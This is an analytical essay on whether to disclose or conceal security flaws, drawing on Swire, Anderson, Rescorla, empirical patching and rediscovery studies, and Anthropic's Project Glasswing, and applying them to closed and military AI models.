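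The model depends on estimating how much an attacker learns from each attempt. The blog Shostack + Friends objected that this is harder than Swire allows, and that a defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions. Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, criticized the comparison with physical security because people notice when someone steals a chair but may not know that someone has broken into their computer. Defenders who cannot see the attempts against them will probably overestimate how much remains secret.

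According to Swire, the open-source view assumes that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, improves the design of defences, and spreads effective defences to other users. Secrecy may be better where any of these assumptions is false. He concludes that disclosure in a military setting tends to help attackers rather than defenders, because the military can identify its own people and order them to install a better defence. Disclosure does more good when a product has many users whom nobody can command, and when its maker cannot reach only the friendly ones.

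A commercial model on a classified network only partly fits Swire's military case. The department can order its units to install a new version, but a private company has to make it. Telling the company about a flaw in confidence therefore fits his information-sharing case. If the company also sells a similar model to the public, a foreign intelligence service can test attacks on that model as often as it likes, so it may have practised before it first attacks the military version. Secrecy protects a model for longer if it exists only on classified networks, but an enemy can still learn something about it by trying different camouflage and watching which vehicles come under fire.

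In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) asked a similar question about information that might help terrorists, such as the weaknesses of nuclear power plants. They found that the effect of publication depends on how likely terrorists are to know the information already and whether the government can use openness to find and fix more weaknesses. If an agency lacked the staff to make repairs, publication would bring little benefit but still do much of the harm.

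A second paper by Swire, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (2006), separated the security motive for secrecy from the commercial one and applied each to open-source software, proprietary software and government systems. Swire found that open-source and proprietary developers behave more alike than most commentators had thought. Open-source security experts use some secrecy, for instance in "stealth" firewalls that hide their presence, and proprietary companies disclose a good deal when large customers insist.

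A defence supplier may hide test results for commercial reasons but cite security. The Department of Defense is a large enough customer to insist on seeing the results. It can do so without asking the supplier to publish them, which avoids most of the security objection.

### Anderson's equivalence argument

Swire's method requires a separate judgement for each kind of system. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, looked for a general answer. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), he argued that, under reasonable assumptions, making flaws easier or harder to find helps or hinders attackers and defenders equally. He developed the argument in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, where "open" and "closed" refer only to how hard it is to find and fix a vulnerability.

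Anderson began with a standard theory of how software becomes more reliable through testing. Suppose a program has many bugs, each with its own rate ε of showing up in a random test. The chance that a given bug survives t tests is then e^(−εt). Testers find the common bugs early, which leaves many rare ones. Adding up the surviving bugs gives a failure rate of about K/t after t tests, where K depends on the quality of the original code. Reliability therefore improves slowly, and a program that is to run for 10,000 hours between failures needs roughly 10,000 hours of testing.

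Now suppose the developer withholds the source code, which makes every bug λ times harder to find. If λ is 5, a bug that took ten minutes to find with the code takes fifty without it. If the defenders had tested with the code, an attacker without it would succeed at a rate of only K/(λt). But if the defenders also have to work without the code, their t tests count as only t/λ tests with it. The attacker's rate is then (1/λ) × K/(t/λ), which is K/t again because the λs cancel.

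Anderson assumed that there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, that the bugs are independent, that people find them at random, and that developers fix them as soon as anyone finds them. He did not think these conditions usually hold. He compared his result to the economic theorem that all well-behaved auctions raise the same revenue under ideal conditions. Real auctions raise very different sums, and the theorem is useful because it points to the conditions that cause the difference.

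The case in which only the defenders see the code matters for closed AI. Anderson expected the insiders' advantage to fade in mass-market software, because tens of thousands of outside testers soon do far more testing than the company's own staff. A classified model doesn't have those outside testers, so its developer keeps the advantage of λ if it tests thoroughly with access to the weights and attackers must work without them. This may be the best theoretical argument for closed weights, but it fails if someone steals the weights or the developer tests too little.

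#### Illustration: a race to find one flaw

A simpler calculation illustrates the equivalence for a single flaw. Suppose that attackers find it at a rate of a per year and defenders at a rate of d per year, independently and at random. The probability that attackers find it first is a/(a+d). The probability that they do so within the first year is a/(a+d) × (1 − e^(−(a+d))).

| Case | a | d | Attackers eventually first | Attackers first within a year |
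|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.2 | 0.3 | 40% | 16% |
| Opened, both rates triple | 0.6 | 0.9 | 40% | 31% |
| Opened, defenders gain more | 0.6 | 1.4 | 30% | 26% |
| Opened, few friendly testers | 0.6 | 0.35 | 63% | 39% |

Tripling both rates leaves the eventual odds at 40%, as Anderson's argument would suggest. Opening the system helps if it attracts defenders faster than attackers, and hurts if few friendly testers come forward. Someone who wants to open a military system therefore needs to know who would test it.

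Openness also makes every discovery happen sooner. On average, someone first finds the flaw after two years in the closed case, compared with eight months when both rates triple. A closed system is therefore safest during the first year in all these examples, even where openness is safer in the long run. With a at 0.6 and d at 1.4, the open system becomes the safer choice only after about two years and nine months. That favours secrecy for a model its developer will soon replace, unless the replacement has the same flaw.

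#### What breaks the symmetry

Late repairs are one reason real systems depart from Anderson's ideal. He cites a study of IBM's mainframe software that found the company fixed bugs the eighth time customers reported them. Customers may also delay installing patches, because a patch can stop a critical system from working. Anderson once gave a vendor a grace period before publication, and the company spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame.

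Anderson writes that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than people who want to break the product. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, and they put considerable effort into breaking the encryption. A military AI system has many hostile testers abroad. They will put more effort into finding its flaws than the department does, unless the department recruits people at home who are just as determined to break it.

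Bugs may also be related, so that finding one leads to many others. Banks protected cash machine PINs for about twenty years with special processors that few people outside the payment industry had studied. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity had held off the attacks but left the flaws in place. AI models probably have related flaws too, since an input that gets past one language model's safeguards often works on others.

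Rare bugs give attackers a further advantage. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker needs only one bug and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will remove about a thousand bugs, with roughly a one in a thousand chance that the attacker's bug is among them.

### Rescorla's doubt

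If a system has that many flaws, fixing a few of them may hardly matter. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla (2004) questioned whether the large effort put into finding and patching vulnerabilities is worthwhile. The usual justification is that each repair leaves attackers with fewer flaws to find, so he looked for signs that software had improved. Anderson reports that Rescorla found vulnerabilities running out only very slowly, and that the data were even consistent with a constant rate of discovery.

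Rescorla explained on a mailing list how disclosing and fixing a flaw could do more harm than good. A flaw that a friendly researcher finds and keeps quiet about causes no intrusions until attackers find it independently or learn of it from a disclosure. If attackers rarely find the same flaw, keeping quiet does little harm. If the researcher discloses it, attackers learn of it at once. Patched systems become only slightly harder to break into, because so many other flaws remain, while unpatched systems become much easier targets.

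Thor Lancelot Simon (2004), replying in the same discussion, rejected the premise about independent discovery because, in his experience, different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla answered that the question was open and understudied. Birger Tödtmann (2004) disputed Rescorla's expectation that a small group of attackers with a private exploit would do only minor damage, arguing that they could put the exploit in a worm and attack a huge number of machines automatically.

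Rescorla's argument also covers only deliberate attacks. Keeping quiet about a flaw that causes accidents risks harm from the first day of use, even if no rival ever discovers it.

#### Illustration: disclosure against a year of secrecy

Another calculation with invented numbers shows how much independent discovery matters. Suppose 1,000 systems share a vulnerability. Each day that one system remains open to someone who knows about the vulnerability counts as one exposed system-day.

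If the developer discloses the vulnerability together with a patch, and half of the remaining users install it in every 30-day period, the exposure of 1,000 systems over a year is 1,000 × 30/ln 2, or about 43,000 system-days. If everyone who knows keeps quiet and nobody patches, there is no exposure until a rival finds the flaw, which happens during the year with probability p. A rival who finds it at a random time has half a year left on average, so the expected exposure is p × 1,000 × 182.5, or p × 182,500 system-days. Disclosure therefore leads to less expected exposure when p is above about 24%.

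| Change to the example | Exposure after disclosure | Break-even yearly chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43,000 | 24% |
| Developer patches every copy at once | 0 | 0% |
| Half install within 180 days | 196,000 | None, secrecy is better |
| No patch exists | 365,000 | None, secrecy is better |
| Flaw would stay secret for two years | 43,000 | 6% |
| Flaw would stay secret for five years | 43,000 | 1% |

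If the developer can patch every copy at once, as with a central service, disclosure beats secrecy on this measure whenever a rival has any chance of finding the flaw. If installation is slow, as on isolated military networks, secrecy leaves less exposure for the first year. At the 180-day pace, this holds even if a rival is certain to find the flaw.

The case for disclosure grows the longer a flaw is kept secret, because the chance that someone else discovers it accumulates and each additional day adds to the harm. An agency that plans to keep a flaw secret for one year but keeps it for five takes a much greater risk than it intended, and EternalBlue is the obvious example.

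If no patch exists, publishing a flaw exposes every system for the whole year unless its users switch it off. Even if a rival were certain to find the flaw, users would have to switch off at least half of the systems immediately for publication to cause no more exposure than secrecy. It is hard to imagine this happening with a web browser used by millions. It is easier to imagine with a military system if the department can order its units to stop using it, but a confidential warning would have the same effect without telling the enemy.

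The calculation seriously oversimplifies by treating every exposed day as equally dangerous. A public disclosure may inform thousands of attackers, rather than just the one who discovers a flaw in secret. But for a targeting system, a single hostile intelligence service may be the attacker that matters most, and its victims would not know they were exposed.

### Choosing a deadline

Coordinated disclosure avoids much of this exposure because the developer prepares the patch in private. Suppose the developer in the example needs 90 days. Publishing immediately would leave all 1,000 systems exposed for that time, raising the total to about 133,000 system-days. A 90-day embargo adds only p × 11,000 to the original 43,000, because it adds exposure only if a rival finds the flaw within those 90 days. With p at 24%, immediate publication would be better only if it made the developer produce the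 patch in less than three days.

The comparison assumes that the developer works on the patch during the embargo without further pressure. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, examined what happens if that assumption is wrong. In their model, a public body such as the CERT Coordination Center sets a protected period, after which it publishes the flaw, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. Working faster costs the vendor more, and the vendor bears only part of its customers' losses from attacks, so it normally releases the patch later than is best for society.

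A deadline affects the vendor's decision because attacks increase after publication and the vendor bears some of the resulting losses. The public body should therefore allow less time than the vendor would choose. It should still allow some, because users are exposed if publication comes before the patch. Arora and colleagues also found that more time does not always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves in other ways, such as switching off a feature, the best deadline becomes shorter, though those who cannot may end up worse off.

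The model doesn't give a single deadline in days, because the right deadline depends on the costs of repair and attack. Anderson notes that an earlier version of the work proposed an alternative, making vendors liable for more of the damage. Liability could be especially useful for classified systems, where a researcher who threatened to publish might go to prison. If researchers can't threaten to publish, the department can write a repair deadline and a penalty into the contract.

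*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models disclosure as a game between vendors, users and a hacker, in which users must decide whether an update is worth the trouble of installing. In this model, disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for unknown vulnerabilities with little effort, because when searching is hard, a published update saves the hacker a lot of work. AI tools that make searching easier should therefore strengthen the case for disclosure, at least for flaws that users can patch quickly.

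### How AI differs from software

The models above mostly assume that someone can fix a flaw once they know about it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against taking this for granted. They were responding to a debate over GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI initially withheld in 2019 because people might use it to mass-produce fake text. OpenAI called its gradual release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics who wanted immediate publication also borrowed from computer security. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, defended its release by saying that malicious actors could build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat.

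Shevlane and Dafoe describe the factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers benefit more if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe place the attackers who gain most in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. The same factors apply to defenders, who also need people to work on a solution, and the solution must be effective and practical to spread.

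Software bugs do well on this list. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Flaws in other fields do worse. In 2003, Matt Blaze published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key and its lock. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

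Many harms from AI, like the master key, are hard to patch because the weakness lies in how people live. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. The trick worked because people recognise one another by voice, which no patch can change. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but a company would have to monitor calls, pay for the computing and put up with false alarms. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. When Grover's developers discarded the articles their detector caught, it had more trouble detecting the rest until they retrained it on many new examples.

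Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research with a potential for misuse will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software bugs does. They reasoned from examples and did not count cases. They also focus mainly on the misuse of AI that works as intended. A flaw in a military model is different because the developer may be able to change the model. In an appendix, they say that when a technology causes harm through its own defects, fixing it is a key solution, and that researchers could delay publication until they have done so.

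Shevlane and Dafoe's list is still useful for flaws in closed models, though some factors favor secrecy and others favor disclosure. Some AI flaws may have no reliable fix, as a later section on individual cases discusses. A large foreign intelligence service may be able to find a flaw without help, so publication might tell it little. A small armed group could be in the Goldilocks zone, unable to discover a pattern that hides a truck from a targeting model but able to paint one. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to consider all potential attackers, not just the most capable.

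Hall and colleagues, who work in computer security, are more confident that their field's experience applies to AI. They point out that AI companies' terms of service forbid or discourage much of the work of finding flaws, and they compare this with software vendors' early hostility to researchers. That conflict eventually led to coordinated disclosure, and they want AI developers to adopt clear procedures of the same kind sooner than software vendors did.

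Their most relevant example is data anonymisation, a technology whose flaws nobody managed to fix completely. Companies and governments used to publish personal data with the names removed, believing this made people anonymous. Some experts had doubts, but practice changed only after researchers identified individuals in data from AOL, Netflix and population registers. Organisations became less willing to publish such data, and computer scientists developed differential privacy, a mathematical way of measuring and limiting how much a released statistic reveals about any one person.

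This partly answers Shevlane and Dafoe, because publishing a flaw that has no patch can still persuade people to stop relying on the technology. But nobody could withdraw the data that organisations had already released, so the people in it stayed exposed. A military agency could also learn of such a flaw from a confidential report, if someone is willing to write one and the agency is willing to believe it.

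Hall and colleagues acknowledge that AI creates problems for which computer security has no ready solution. If a model has memorised private records, it is unclear whether the person who discovers this should tell the developer, the owner of the data or the people the records describe. Openness about tests can also make them less useful, because developers who know exactly how an agency will score a model can train it to do well on that measure without otherwise improving it. An agency therefore has good reason to keep its test questions secret, though not necessarily the results.

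They offer less guidance on misuse. They compare AI with encrypted messaging and Tor, a tool for anonymous browsing, because these protect journalists and dissidents but are also used by criminals. They call the parallel limited and say computer security has no equivalent to fears of an existential threat from AI. They also cite Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity might be a better comparison, because vulnerabilities are hard to fix there too. Biologists are more cautious than programmers about publishing dangerous findings, and governments take more of the responsibility. The customs of computer security seem the better guide for AI flaws that developers can fix quickly.

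## What happened to software after flaws were disclosed

Researchers have measured several quantities that the theories leave open, though nearly always for ordinary software. They have timed vendors' patches, counted attacks before and after publication, and estimated how often two people find the same flaw. They could not choose at random which flaws to publish, so the published flaws in these studies may differ from unpublished ones in ways that also affect the outcome.

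### Publicity and patching times

Much of the evidence on vendors comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). The paper combines records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran the Bugtraq mailing list. Some flaws in the data became public before the vendor had a patch, while others stayed private until the vendor had finished one.

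The study used survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, to estimate the chance that a patch would be released on a given day if none had been released yet. The method can treat a flaw as secret for its first few weeks and public afterwards, and it can include flaws that still had no patch when the data ended. Once a flaw was public, the daily chance of a patch was nearly two and a half times as high.

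*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the work, estimated that publishing a flaw immediately brought its patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors were also faster to fix severe flaws and slower to fix flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. Arora and colleagues thought vendors might have responded faster to CERT/CC because it had better lines of communication with them and provided valuable analysis.

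A gain of 29 days is substantial, but it doesn't justify immediate publication. In the previous section's example of a developer who needs 90 days, publishing at once reduced total exposure only if it cut that time to less than three days. The 29-day gain supports a deadline better than immediate publication, because a deadline puts some of the same pressure on the vendor while the flaw is still secret.

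Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, plotted figures from 2001 to 2003 that the authors had released. It presented the curve as a challenge to the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. A simple plot like this can mislead because researchers may be more willing to publish minor flaws, which vendors would patch later anyway. The statistical model is the better guide because it adjusts for severity, but it can only adjust for recorded differences.

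In February 2022, Google's Project Zero reviewed 376 flaws that it had reported between 2019 and 2021 under its 90-day disclosure deadline. Vendors had fixed 93.4% of them. In 2021, vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw, down from about 80 three years earlier, and overran the deadline and its grace period only once. The average varied widely by vendor, from 25 days for Linux to 83 for Microsoft and 109 for Oracle.

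These figures have no comparison group. Vendors were adopting faster update cycles in those years for other reasons, and Project Zero warned that its reports might get unusually quick attention because everyone knows it will publish. The record shows that most large vendors can usually meet a 90-day deadline, but not how long they would have taken without one.

Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) also used survival analysis in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* and found that vendors patched faster under legislative pressure. Legal pressure may therefore help where researchers can't threaten to publish flaws, as with classified systems.

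### Attacks before and after publication

In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras, then at the security company Symantec, looked for attacks that exploited software flaws before anyone had announced them. They used records of which program files had appeared on 11 million computers running Symantec's software, and when. They took files that analysts had later identified as exploits and searched the older records for them.

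"Before We Knew It" identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had known were used that early. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before the flaw became public, and most reached only a few machines. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

Both sides of the disclosure debate can cite these results. There were far more attacks after publication, mostly by people who had not known of the flaw. But the attackers who already knew of it had ten months to exploit it before victims could install a patch. A spy agency that wants to enter a few military networks is more like the early attackers than the later ones, so keeping a flaw secret gives those networks the least protection against spy agencies, which are their operators' main worry.

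Eighteen flaws is a small sample, and the method misses flaws that nobody disclosed and attacks that left no program file behind. Some secret attacks may therefore have lasted much longer than 312 days.

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham compared flaws made public through full disclosure with flaws made public through limited channels that told the vendor first. They used alerts from a security company that monitored its clients' networks. After full disclosure, the first attack was likely to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the monitored firms. The effect was larger when many other flaws were disclosed at the same time, perhaps because defenders were busy.

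The total number of attacks did not change, but full disclosure moved them earlier, when fewer firms had protected themselves. This supports an embargo more than permanent secrecy, since the flaws in both groups eventually became public. The alerts also came only from attacks that the monitoring company knew how to recognise.

### How a time to exploitation can be negative

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes more recent figures on how soon attackers use a flaw. It counts the days from the release of a patch to the first known attack, so a negative number means the attack came first. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024, and Mandiant estimates −7 for 2025.

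The number is negative when an attack comes before the patch. Suppose attackers first used one flaw 60 days before its patch, and three others 5, 12 and 15 days after theirs. The mean is −7 days, although three of the four attacks began after the patch. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) takes the real figure to mean that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released". That may be true, but a mean can't establish it, because a few secret attacks that began long before the patch could make it negative.

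*State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report from VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited vulnerabilities, lists 884 flaws for which the first evidence of attacks emerged in 2025. For about seven in ten, the known attacks began after the day the flaw's CVE record appeared. Attackers had used the other 28.96% on or before that day, up from 23.6% in 2024.

A CVE date only approximates the date of disclosure, and Garrity acknowledged in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that the reality is more complex. If a vendor announces a flaw on Monday and the CVE record appears on Thursday, an attack on Wednesday looks like a zero-day even though the attacker may have read the announcement.

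Both companies also count only flaws that somebody exploited. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the CVE records published in those months. The ratio was as high as 2.7% in the second half of 2023, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). It has fallen because the number of published flaws has grown faster than the number of exploited ones. Nobody has reported an attack on the great majority of new flaws, so the figure of −7 days describes only the small share known to have been exploited.

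The ratio leaves out successful attacks that nobody noticed. If a foreign agency quietly used a flaw in a military network, the attack would probably never appear in either company's records, so the 1.4% figure should not reassure anyone who defends such a network.

More attacks before the patch would weaken the case for secrecy, because disclosure cannot have alerted attackers who already knew of the flaw. Attacks after the patch are harder to interpret. Some attackers learned of the flaw from the announcement, while others may have found it independently but not used it until after the patch, and the two groups cannot be told apart by date alone.

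### Whether bug-hunting uses up the flaws

Rescorla doubted that finding and fixing flaws leaves noticeably fewer for attackers. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tested this in *Milk or Wine* (2006), using OpenBSD, a free operating system whose programmers put unusual effort into security. They traced 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years back through the public code to the versions in which they first appeared.

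Tracing the flaws mattered because programmers kept adding new code with new flaws, so the total number of reports could hold steady even as the old code improved. Of the reported flaws, 62% predated the first version in the study. Reports of these old flaws became less frequent over time. The decline was statistically significant but slow, since the typical old flaw went unreported for at least 2.6 years after the study period began.

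Discoveries of flaws declined in one carefully maintained system, which suggests that fewer were left to find. But people may also have lost interest in searching the old code, and Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard anyone had looked.

That pace is too slow to improve an AI model much if its developer replaces it every few months, unless the fixes carry over to the next model.

### How often two people find the same flaw

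Rescorla's argument against disclosing flaws depends on how often other people rediscover the same flaws. Two studies in 2017 estimated this rate, and their estimates differed by about a factor of three.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US military, obtained data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group that had built or acquired them. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), they checked how many of the underlying flaws had become public. An exploit and its vulnerability lasted 6.9 years on average after the initial discovery. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile.

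Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws in the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL, looking for those that more than one person had reported. Their paper, *Taking Stock* (2017), estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws were rediscovered within a year. For Android, the rate was about 14% within 60 days and 20% within 90.

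The studies drew on different kinds of flaws. The private group kept valuable exploits and had reason to prefer flaws that others would not easily find. Herr and colleagues used flaws that researchers had reported to vendors, often for a bounty. Thousands of people search those vendors' products with similar tools, so some of the flaws may have been quite easy to find.

The two studies also counted different events. Ablon and Bogart could detect a rediscovery only if someone made the flaw public, so their figure leaves out any flaw that a second intelligence agency found and kept secret. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate private reports, but these usually stop once the vendor patches the flaw. Both studies therefore probably missed some rediscoveries.

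Both estimates are below 24%, the threshold at which disclosure became better than a year of secrecy in the previous section's first example. For two years of secrecy, the threshold was 6%, which is just above RAND's estimate and far below the estimate from the bounty programmes. These comparisons depend on the example's invented patching speed, and neither study measured how often a hostile government finds a particular flaw.

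Both estimates also predate AI tools that can search large amounts of code. Duplicate reports to Linux maintainers suggest that the rate has since risen. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) lists 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2017 calculations on the new reports.

### Open and proprietary software

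Published vulnerability counts are a poor way to compare open and proprietary software. A product may have more published flaws because it is larger, because more people look for flaws in it, or because its owner announces every fix. A proprietary vendor can fix a flaw that its own staff found and never mention it. An open-source project can also fix a flaw without saying why it changed the code, but anyone can read the change.

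*Is open source security a myth*, a 2011 study by Guido Schryen, compared published flaws and patches in 17 widely used packages. He found no significant difference between open and closed development in how flaws became known or how vendors patched them. Differences between vendors seemed to matter more. With only 17 packages, he could easily have missed a real difference of moderate size.

Arora and colleagues found that open-source vendors patched faster. They studied more flaws, but their data came from the early 2000s and covered the flaws that reached CERT/CC or SecurityFocus. Project Zero's averages also show faster fixes for Linux than for Microsoft. Linux developers can put a fix into the public code as soon as it is ready, whereas Microsoft normally waits for its monthly update, which it has to test on many kinds of customers' machines. A Linux user may still wait weeks for a distributor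 to package the fix.

Ablon and Bogart also compared the lifetimes of exploits for open and closed code and found no clear difference. None of these studies controls well for both a product's size and how many people use it. The studies give no good reason to think that publishing source code by itself makes software much safer or much more dangerous.

### What Project Glasswing found

Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic's partners used its Mythos model to search their own software for flaws, and Anthropic itself searched open-source projects. Both efforts show how quickly flaws get fixed when finding them is no longer the difficult part.

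The partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic's own scanning of open-source code added 5,500 by October. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that more than 33,000 of the total were critical or high-severity. The partners' number comes from a survey that only 33 organisations answered, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026). Anthropic expects the true figure to be at least five times higher.

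Punto Informatico also reports a little over 9,300 patches so far, or about seven for every hundred vulnerabilities, although one patch can repair several. Outsiders can't check the number of patches or vulnerabilities, because most of the software belongs to the partners, who verified the flaws themselves.

The open-source results are easier to examine because Anthropic (2026) has a public dashboard showing how many findings have reached each stage between discovery and repair. A post on an open-source security mailing list preserved some of the dashboard's figures from May 22.

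| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The columns don't match perfectly. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company removed many reports from its totals in November after noticing that they repeated its own earlier findings. Many of the later reports were also recent, so maintainers had had little time to respond.

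#### How many of the findings were real

By November, outside security firms that Anthropic hired had reviewed 6,376 of the suspected flaws, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). The rate may be different for the rest, because Anthropic prioritizes flaws that look severe, and those might be easier or harder to confirm.

Anthropic counts a finding as confirmed if the bug is real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. Maintainers count a bug as a vulnerability only if it lets an attacker do something the project promises to prevent. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the maintainer of curl, a program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities. He rated six as low severity. The other nine were still awaiting assessment, according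 to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

VulnCheck uses the curl reports to question the 94.2% figure. The curl reports came from a newer scanning service that leaves much of the checking to maintainers, while the 94.2% applies only to findings that an outside firm has reviewed, so both rates can be right. The curl rate may be more useful to a volunteer who has to read the reports.

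Claude and software maintainers also disagreed about how severe the flaws were. Garrity calculated that, among the findings both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that highly. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), similarly reported that outside reviewers had confirmed only 62.4% of the apparently severe flaws they checked as both real and severe.

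#### Why so few had patches

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. First, the 90-day period for most reports had barely begun. Second, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic can miss those fixes. Third, the maintainers were overloaded, and several asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

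There is also a backlog of flaws to report. Of the 6,009 findings that outside firms had confirmed by November, Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 through that route. Others had already reported some of the rest, but Anthropic says that it and its partners have also confirmed many bugs that they haven't had the capacity to report. The people who could patch those bugs may not know about them.

To shorten the queue, Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without an outside check, in some cases at their request. Maintainers get the information sooner this way but have to sort out the false alarms themselves.

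Organisations that searched their own code did better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. Companies using another Anthropic tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies repairing their own code, whereas most open-source fixes depend on volunteers.

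Firefox is open source, but Mozilla pays programmers to maintain it, so the difference has more to do with staff than with whether outsiders can read the code. The developer of a closed AI model is usually a company with paid engineers, so it may be able to handle a number of reports that would overwhelm a volunteer project, if its engineers know how to fix the flaws and it assigns them to the work.

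#### The critics' count

VulnCheck judged the programme much more harshly. It counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, fewer than 1% of the 37,966 suspected flaws. But most of the suspected flaws had not reached a maintainer, so this percentage mainly reflects how slowly they were checked and reported.

The dashboard's count of 629 patches is almost three times the ledger's. This may be because the ledger includes details of a finding only after its disclosure period has ended. Garrity noticed a similar gap in September, when the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202, and suspected careless bookkeeping. VulnCheck says Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between September and November. The dashboard's total rose by 208 over roughly the same period.

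Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of another of its own findings. VulnCheck also treats some 1,650 duplicates as evidence that other people had found the flaws first. Those entries show that the model kept finding the same bugs, but they are weak evidence of how often rivals would find them.

Only two of the 442 CVE records that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic describe flaws that attackers are known to have used. Across all flaws found with AI tools, VulnCheck counted 14 out of 1,061 in the first half of 2026. It concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Known attacks could also be rare because private reporting worked and users installed the patches before attackers were ready. Many of the records are also only a few months old.

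The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that he found something "fishy" about the May figures, and he objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding details.

Anthropic's ledger partly addresses his point with hash commitments. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing even one letter produces a completely different code. Anthropic publishes the hash of each finding while the flaw is secret. When it later releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the finding hasn't been altered. An agency or researcher who knows of a secret flaw could do the same. The hash doesn't show that the flaw is real, though, and readers can't judge that until the document is released.

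### Old bugs in public code, and flaws in compiled programs

One of Glasswing's first results was a flaw that Mythos found in OpenBSD, which Ozment and Schechter had also studied. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a technical post in which Anthropic's testers discussed the flaw, which would have let an attacker crash a machine remotely. It was 27 years old, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Launches Project Glasswing, Restricts Access to Claude Mythos Cyber Model*. The flaw is a strong counterexample to "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," the programmer Eric Raymond's 1999 statement of a common belief about open-source software.

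The flaw was already in OpenBSD's code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter covered, but their count omits it because nobody had reported it. OpenBSD's programmers regularly audit their code, and anyone else could have read it. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes another case, in which Claude examined 25 open-source projects and found two conflicting settings that had gone unnoticed for 21 years. One setting required users to prove their identity with a certificate, and the other unintentionally turned that check off.

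These cases disprove the claim that many readers find every bug. They don't show that outside readers are useless, because a list of surviving flaws leaves out the ones readers caught. Making code public doesn't ensure that a capable person will read the relevant lines, but it did let a company outside the OpenBSD project run the search that finally found the flaw.

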